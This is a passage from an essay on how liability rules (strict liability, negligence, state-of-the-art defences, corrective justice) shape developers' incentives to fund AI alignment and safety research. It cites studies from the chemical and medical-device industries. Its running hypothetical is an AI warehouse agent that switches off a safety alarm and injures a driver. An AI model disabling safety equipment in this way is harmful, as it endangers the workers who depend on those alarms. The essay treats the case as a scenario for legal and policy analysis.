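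In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues for relying mainly on liability, with a smaller role for regulation. He says regulators need some agreement about a risk before they can write rules for it, and experts disagree widely about AI, whereas a court can wait to see what a system does. Regulators are also better at enforcing known safety practices than at making companies look for new ones. These are good reasons to keep liability for accidents that courts can deal with, but they are weaker for catastrophes, because the punitive damages Weil proposes require an estimate of the same disputed risk. He answers that a jury has seen the system fail and so knows more than a regulator did. But that is true only if the first failure is small enough for courts to keep working.

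Weil does not oppose advance rules if they leave tort claims intact. Judges sometimes read a regulatory scheme as displacing tort law, so he wants any new statute to include a clause ruling this out. Without one, a court might decide that federal approval of the warehouse agent, under a law meant to prevent catastrophes, barred a state negligence claim, and the driver would lose $2 million.

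## What each theory implies for alignment research

A liability rule can give developers good reason to take care but very little reason to do research. Taking care means using safety methods that already exist, while alignment research includes finding new ways to keep AI systems doing what people intend and discovering new ways in which they go wrong. The simulated workplace test was research when engineers first devised it, and running it became part of taking care once the test was standard. In the careful case, a law requiring developers to use every known safety method would not have helped the driver, because the developer had already used them all. Only a better method, which nobody had yet invented, could have exposed the agent's tendency to silence alarms.

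### Research that pays for itself

In the economists' model, the developer spends $2 million on standard testing, which leaves two expected injuries over ten years, or $4 million of harm. Suppose it could spend another $2.5 million to develop a test that catches more of the dangerous behaviour. That would reduce the expected injuries to 0.5, or $1 million of harm. The research would prevent $3 million of harm for $2.5 million, so society would be $500,000 better off.

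| Developer's choice | Spending on safety | Expected harm left | Total cost | Developer pays under strict liability | Developer pays under negligence tied to current practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard testing only | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Standard testing and research | $4.5 million | $1 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |

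Under strict liability, the developer bears the total cost, so it does the research. Under a negligence rule that accepts standard testing as reasonable care, it already pays nothing for injuries. Research would add $2.5 million to its costs and benefit only the people it might otherwise have injured. This is one reason Guerra, Parisi and Pi want manufacturers to pay when nobody was careless. They argue in *Liability for Robots* that more spending on research and safety updates could, in principle, prevent most of the accidents that no court would blame on a defect.

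A defender of negligence could reply that a court might treat the missing research as carelessness, since it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Developers would then do the research to avoid paying for injuries. But the court would have to decide, years later, what a project that nobody ran would have discovered, and the driver would often lose under the ordinary rules of proof. Suppose a $1 million project had a 40 percent chance of finding a fix that would prevent all $4 million of harm. The project would be worth running because it would prevent $1.6 million of harm on average. Yet the driver could not show that it would more probably than not have prevented the injury, so a developer that skipped it would pay nothing. Much worthwhile research has less than an even chance of success, and developers could skip all of it without paying unless courts relaxed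 the rules of proof, as Judge Calabresi did for the drug overdose in *Zuchowicz*.

Under negligence, a developer can even lose money by discovering a new test. Once engineers generally know about the test, reasonable care includes running it. If running it costs each developer $500,000, the cost of reasonable care rises from $2 million to $2.5 million. A company might accept this if the test cost its rivals more, but otherwise it has a financial reason not to raise the standard of care.

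### Research that others can use

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer keeps the full benefit of its research, but alignment methods are mostly ideas, which other companies can copy. Suppose the new test costs $4 million to develop, and five developers with similar agents can then each use it to prevent $3 million of harm. The test would prevent $15 million of harm in total, yet no developer would fund it alone, because doing so would save that developer only $3 million in damages under strict liability and nothing under negligence tied to current practice.

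The five developers could share the cost. Under strict liability, each would pay $800,000 and come out $2.2 million ahead. But each would do even better if the other four paid $1 million apiece, because it would then save $3 million without paying anything. If two or three of them hold out, the project may never start. Under negligence, they have no reason to negotiate, because the research saves none of them any money. Guerra, Parisi and Pi expect their rule to produce the best level of investment in safety research, but this holds only for research whose benefits stay with the company that paid for it.

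Chemical companies face the same difficulty when they test their products. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, suggested that manufacturers could claim copyright in their safety studies and charge any company that relied on them. Copyright would protect a developer's test data, though not the idea behind a new test. A patent might protect some methods, but charging rivals for an alignment technique would slow its spread, and everyone wants them to use it. Wagner also mentions that chemical companies pooled money for an institute that tested a limited number of high-priority chemicals. AI developers could do the same, or governments could pay for the research.

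AI companies publish safety research that their rivals can use for free, such as Anthropic's assessment of its own security incidents. They presumably have reasons other than liability for doing so, including reputation, recruitment and the convictions of their staff, so these calculations cover only the incentive that liability would add.

### Reasons not to know

Wagner's main argument concerns a different obstacle, which is that a company's own research can be used against it. When she wrote, there was no toxicity research on more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce, and she blamed this partly on tort law. Somebody who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause that cancer. The manufacturer is best placed to do the research, and if it does none, probably nobody else will, and the victim will have no case.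 Wagner concluded that a rational manufacturer would choose ignorance, because its research might supply the proof the victim needs.

She distinguished questions that science cannot answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, an experimenter would have to feed it to three million animals and compare them with three million others, for up to two years. AI developers can run a simulated workplace millions of times without harming anyone, though it is difficult to make the simulation resemble a real warehouse. More research funding could therefore remove much of the ignorance about AI systems.

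A developer gains more from ignorance when victims cannot easily trace their injuries. The warehouse driver needs no scientific study, because the agent's records show that it switched off the alarm. Wagner accepted that her argument might not apply to injuries that appear at once. It applies much better to slow harms with many possible causes. Suppose a developer sells an AI system that gives advice on diet and supplements, and there is a 20 percent chance that its advice will gradually damage the kidneys of five users, who would lose $2 million each. The expected harm is $2 million. A $200,000 study would reveal any fault, which the developer could then correct for $1 million. The expected cost of the study and correction is $400,000, so the study is worthwhile.

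If every injured user could prove the cause, strict liability would lead the developer to run the study. If only one in ten could, the developer would expect to pay $200,000 for injuries and would save money by skipping the study. Under a negligence rule based on current industry practice, it would expect to pay nothing if nobody in the industry ran such studies.

Ramakrishnan notes that a record of thorough testing can help a developer show that it took care, but can also show that it knew about a danger and released the system anyway. That could lead a jury to add punitive damages to the compensation. He adds that regulators push the makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products to test them and report the dangers, while AI developers face much less of this pressure. He thinks it would be unwise to assume that AI companies are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products,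 though he doesn't claim that they care only about money.

Strict liability removes only part of the problem. The developer would have to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, but juries could still award punitive damages and larger sums for pain and suffering against a company that did know. Ramakrishnan also thinks that strict liability makes evidence of causation more damaging, because victims have little else to prove. In his example, a developer chooses between publishing its model's weights and offering access only through its own servers, which can record how people use the model. If criminals use the model in a cyberattack, those records may identify it, whereas published weights leave no such records. Publishing the weights is therefore safer for the developer in court, though riskier for the public. Under negligence, a jury might find it careless to choose the riskier release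 without a good reason, but carelessness doesn't matter under strict liability, so nothing offsets the advantage of leaving no records.

### Making ignorance expensive

Wagner proposed changing who has to prove causation. If a manufacturer had not done even minimal testing, courts would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness, provided the plaintiff had been exposed to it and the illness could plausibly have come from it. The manufacturer could try to prove otherwise. If it had done the minimal tests, the plaintiff would have to prove causation as before. If it had done comprehensive tests and found the product safe, nobody could sue it. Manufacturers would have five to ten years to prepare.

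In the diet example, the presumption would let all five injured users recover, so the developer would again expect to pay $2 million if it skipped the study, and would therefore run it. It might also have to pay other users whose kidneys had failed for unrelated reasons. Wagner accepted that the presumption might punish some companies beyond the harm they did, but defended it partly because minimal testing was cheap. She thought a single laboratory test on bacteria, costing $2,000 to $4,000 per chemical, might be enough at first.

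That test also shows the weakness of a checklist, since by the estimates she cites it may miss more than half of the chemicals that cause cancer in rodents. She still preferred clear requirements, because companies can only plan around rules they can predict. An equivalent list for AI agents might include the simulated workplace test, but it would go out of date much faster than a list for chemicals. A developer that had completed the listed tests would also have no legal reason to look further.

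Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages instead. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay more than compensation, either to the plaintiff or to the government, if it had failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident or to take reasonable steps to do so, or if it had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors might have to pay with their own money. They might also have to pay if the company had not used a precaution that a comparable developer was using and that might have prevented the disaster. That last proposal would give a developer that had paid for a new precaution some reason to publicise it, because the officers and directors of rivals that did not use it would risk having to pay after a disaster.

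The extra damages would have to be higher the fewer victims can prove their case. If one in ten of the people with damaged kidneys can do so under strict liability, the study becomes the cheaper choice only when the extra damages exceed $2 million per successful plaintiff. The proposal has a gap under negligence, because a developer that ran all the standard tests and deliberately looked no further would usually win and owe no extra damages, unless the court treated the refusal to look as carelessness.

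Courts could also order a company that failed to study its product to fund the research. The law professor Alexandra Lahav proposed this "knowledge remedy," and Wagner's *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) builds on it. The remedy would suit the diet system well, because the users' main difficulty is that nobody knows whether the system harmed them.

Ramakrishnan came to prefer regulation in advance fairly recently. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging. Regulation can also punish companies for what they find, so it needs careful design. Wagner (2004) observed that environmental laws did not require companies to assess the harm they might be doing, and imposed additional regulation on those that did so voluntarily.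 Companies therefore had reason to stay silent, and when the stakes were high they also spent money discrediting public research. Rules for AI would avoid this only if they required every developer of a given kind of system to test it, whatever the tests were likely to show.

### What a state-of-the-art defence does to research

Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do research only if it has to pay for harm that current methods cannot prevent. The European Union's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered can remove that reason. If a court accepts the defence for the $4 million of harm that remains after standard testing, the developer pays $2 million without the research and $4.5 million with it, the same amounts as under negligence tied to current practice.

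Publishing the new test would also prevent rivals from arguing that the defect was undiscoverable, perhaps even in agents they had already sold. All five developers would then share an interest in nobody inventing the test. If one of them invented it and kept it secret, that developer would presumably lose the defence while its rivals kept it.

The incentive changes if courts follow the English judge in the contaminated blood case and refuse the defence for known kinds of danger. The developer would then have to pay the $4 million, so research into better detection would be worthwhile again. But research that reveals a completely new kind of danger, as Betley and colleagues' discovery about insecure code did, would still deprive the industry of its defence. A company thinking only about its legal bills would therefore prefer to study dangers that are already known.

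Wagner points out that some American courts accept a similar defence and others don't, and that the plaintiff usually chooses where to sue. A manufacturer whose testing fell slightly short of the state of the art could lose the defence and also have its own test results used as evidence against it. This is why she wanted reliable immunity for companies that tested thoroughly.

### Evidence from other industries

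Economists have studied liability's effect on research mainly in manufacturing and medical devices. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product liability, research and development, and innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure how much liability they faced. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research relative to their size. At the average level, liability raised research spending by 15 percent. At very high levels, liability discouraged innovation.

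The study compares different companies at roughly the same time, so some of the pattern may arise because inventive companies attract more lawsuits. It also counts all product research, not only safety research. That difference may be small for a maker of power tools, but an AI developer could spend most of a larger research budget on making models more capable, which might create new risks faster than alignment researchers could deal with the old ones. The reversal at high levels also matters, since a developer of the most advanced models could face claims far larger than any a typical manufacturer faced in 1980.

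In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that limited how much injured patients could recover from doctors and hospitals. According to a draft of the paper, patents on medical instruments fell by about 14 percent in states that capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering. The fall was largest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. This is apparently because doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that reduces the risk of injury, and manufacturers invent it for them. If that holds for AI, making hospitals or warehouses liable could encourage developers to do safety research, because these customers would pay more for an agent that left the alarms alone.

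But liability can also stop companies from supplying useful things. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Hundreds of patients who could no longer collect from Vitek sued DuPont, which had supplied it with a polymer. Large chemical companies then stopped selling materials to all kinds of implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that innovation in implants fell sharply, while innovation in polymers did not. An earlier version reported that implant patents dropped by 36 percent compared with patents on other medical devices, even after leaving out jaw and breast implants, the two kinds at the centre of the lawsuits. Congress largely exempted the suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patents recovered over the following years.

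Galasso and Luo thought the same thing might happen in artificial intelligence, where a few large companies supply many small ones. A developer might refuse to allow its model to be used in a warehouse containing ammonia because the sales would be too small to justify the risk. That would protect drivers, but it would also remove agents that injure fewer people than night managers do. The comparison with DuPont is weaker as an argument for exempting developers, because DuPont sold a general-purpose material and had no part in designing the jaw joints, whereas a developer's training largely determines how its agent behaves.

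The most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), looks at lawsuits that have already begun. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit over one kind of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that kind. These lawsuits took about seven years on average. Competitors selling the same kind of device also slowed down, by about half as much. The companies' other products did not suffer, and new applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended.

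Meanwhile, the defendants filed more safety-related patents, both in number and as a share of all their patents. Deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo caution that they did not know how many patients used each device, so they could not measure how often it hurt someone.

This evidence suggests that lawsuits push companies towards safer products but long delay their introduction. The delay could be more serious in AI, since developers now replace their models several times a year. The effects might also spread further. A device company can keep selling heart valves while it defends its hip implants in court, but an AI developer often uses one model for its chatbot, coding assistant and warehouse agent, so a fault in that model could affect all of them.

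The same study indirectly supports the idea that companies benefit from not disclosing problems. From 1999 to 2019, the American regulator kept reports of problems with about 100 categories of device in a database that it never disclosed to the public. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, while additional reports in the hidden database did not. They also mention that lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the plaintiff may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A developer that retrained its agent after the driver's injury could face the same problem.

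None of these studies measured spending on AI safety, and patents, the usual measure of innovation, would miss much of the relevant research because AI companies seldom patent alignment methods. The studies do make it implausible that liability always stifles innovation or always encourages safety.

### Finding out as a duty to the people at risk

Under corrective justice, a company owes a duty of care to the people it puts at risk, so failing to look for those risks is careless. A developer that has not tried to find out what its agent does near safety equipment has been careless toward the people who work there, just as a motorist who never looks at the road is careless even if he brakes well. Wagner left corrective justice out of her analysis because she thought it offered little insight into what behaviour is reasonable. She was right to the extent that the theory doesn't specify how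 many tests a company should run.

The cricket club in *Bolton v Stone* had thirty years of experience to show that the danger was small. A company with no record lacks that evidence, and it would be unfair to let its ignorance help it against the person it injured. American courts have accepted a similar principle. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the widow of an insulation worker who had breathed asbestos dust for more than thirty years. The manufacturers had never tested how their products affected the workers who used them. The court held that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its own product, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved."

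That duty clearly covers the $200,000 study of the diet system, because the danger is serious and the developer knows how to look for it. It less clearly covers inventing a new test for the warehouse agent. If the agent poses a substantial risk that no known method can reduce, the developer can respect the driver's rights by withholding it, without doing any research. Corrective justice therefore gives the developer a choice between learning more and not releasing the agent. An economist would count withholding a useful agent as a loss, and therefore as a reason to do the research.

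The theories also disagree about whether a developer with more customers should do more research. The $2.5 million project is worthwhile on the deterrence account because 2,000 warehouses use the agent. With fewer than about 1,670, it would cost more than the harm it prevented. A theorist of corrective justice counts the risk to each visitor rather than the total, and so would not ask for more research from a company just because it had more customers. If the risk at each warehouse is too small to wrong anybody, even the largest developer would not have owed the driver the research.

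Where the duty to investigate does apply, it gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it expects to pay. Under the deterrence account, liability gives a company no reason for care if it is confident that no victim will ever trace an injury to it. Under corrective justice, that company's position is worse, because the people it has wronged may never find out. If, as Coleman holds, it already owes them repair, it has a reason to find out who they are. Even on Zipursky's theory, a power to sue is no use to people who don't know they have been wronged, so lawmakers have a reason to require disclosure.

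It is unclear whether companies respond to duties, and threatening them with payment may weaken any response. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks of counting late parents, six of the centres began to charge ten shekels, then less than $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four charged no fine. Lateness at the six centres rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The most likely explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

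An AI company could come to regard $2 million for each injury in the same way, as the price of skipping a test. Under corrective justice this would be a mistake about what damages are for, because paying for a wrong does not give anyone permission to commit it. The experiment is limited evidence about companies. The fine was tiny, it replaced no earlier penalty, and parents knew the teachers personally. Developers already face lawsuits for much larger sums, and a driver's damaged lungs are a far more serious harm than the teachers' inconvenience. The risk that companies will treat damages as a price is greatest where payments are small and predictable, for example if a law capped damages at a low figure. Engineers who had argued for more testing because people might get hurt could then be told that the company had already budgeted for the injuries.

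Developers owe much less under corrective justice when nobody has a claim against them. A company that never studied its diet system, and was lucky enough to harm nobody, has no one to repay. It also has no duty of this kind to people endangered by other companies. If one of the five developers invents the $4 million test, people near its own agents receive $3 million of the benefit, and people near its rivals' agents receive the other $12 million. The second group has claims against the rivals but generally not against the inventor, because tort law generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers. A developer that discovers a serious flaw in a training method the whole industry uses must deal with the flaw in its own systems, but it need not warn anyone else unless it helped to create their danger, for instance by supplying the method or the model. It may still have strong moral reasons to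 publish what it knows, and a legislature can require it to do so or pay for the research with public money.
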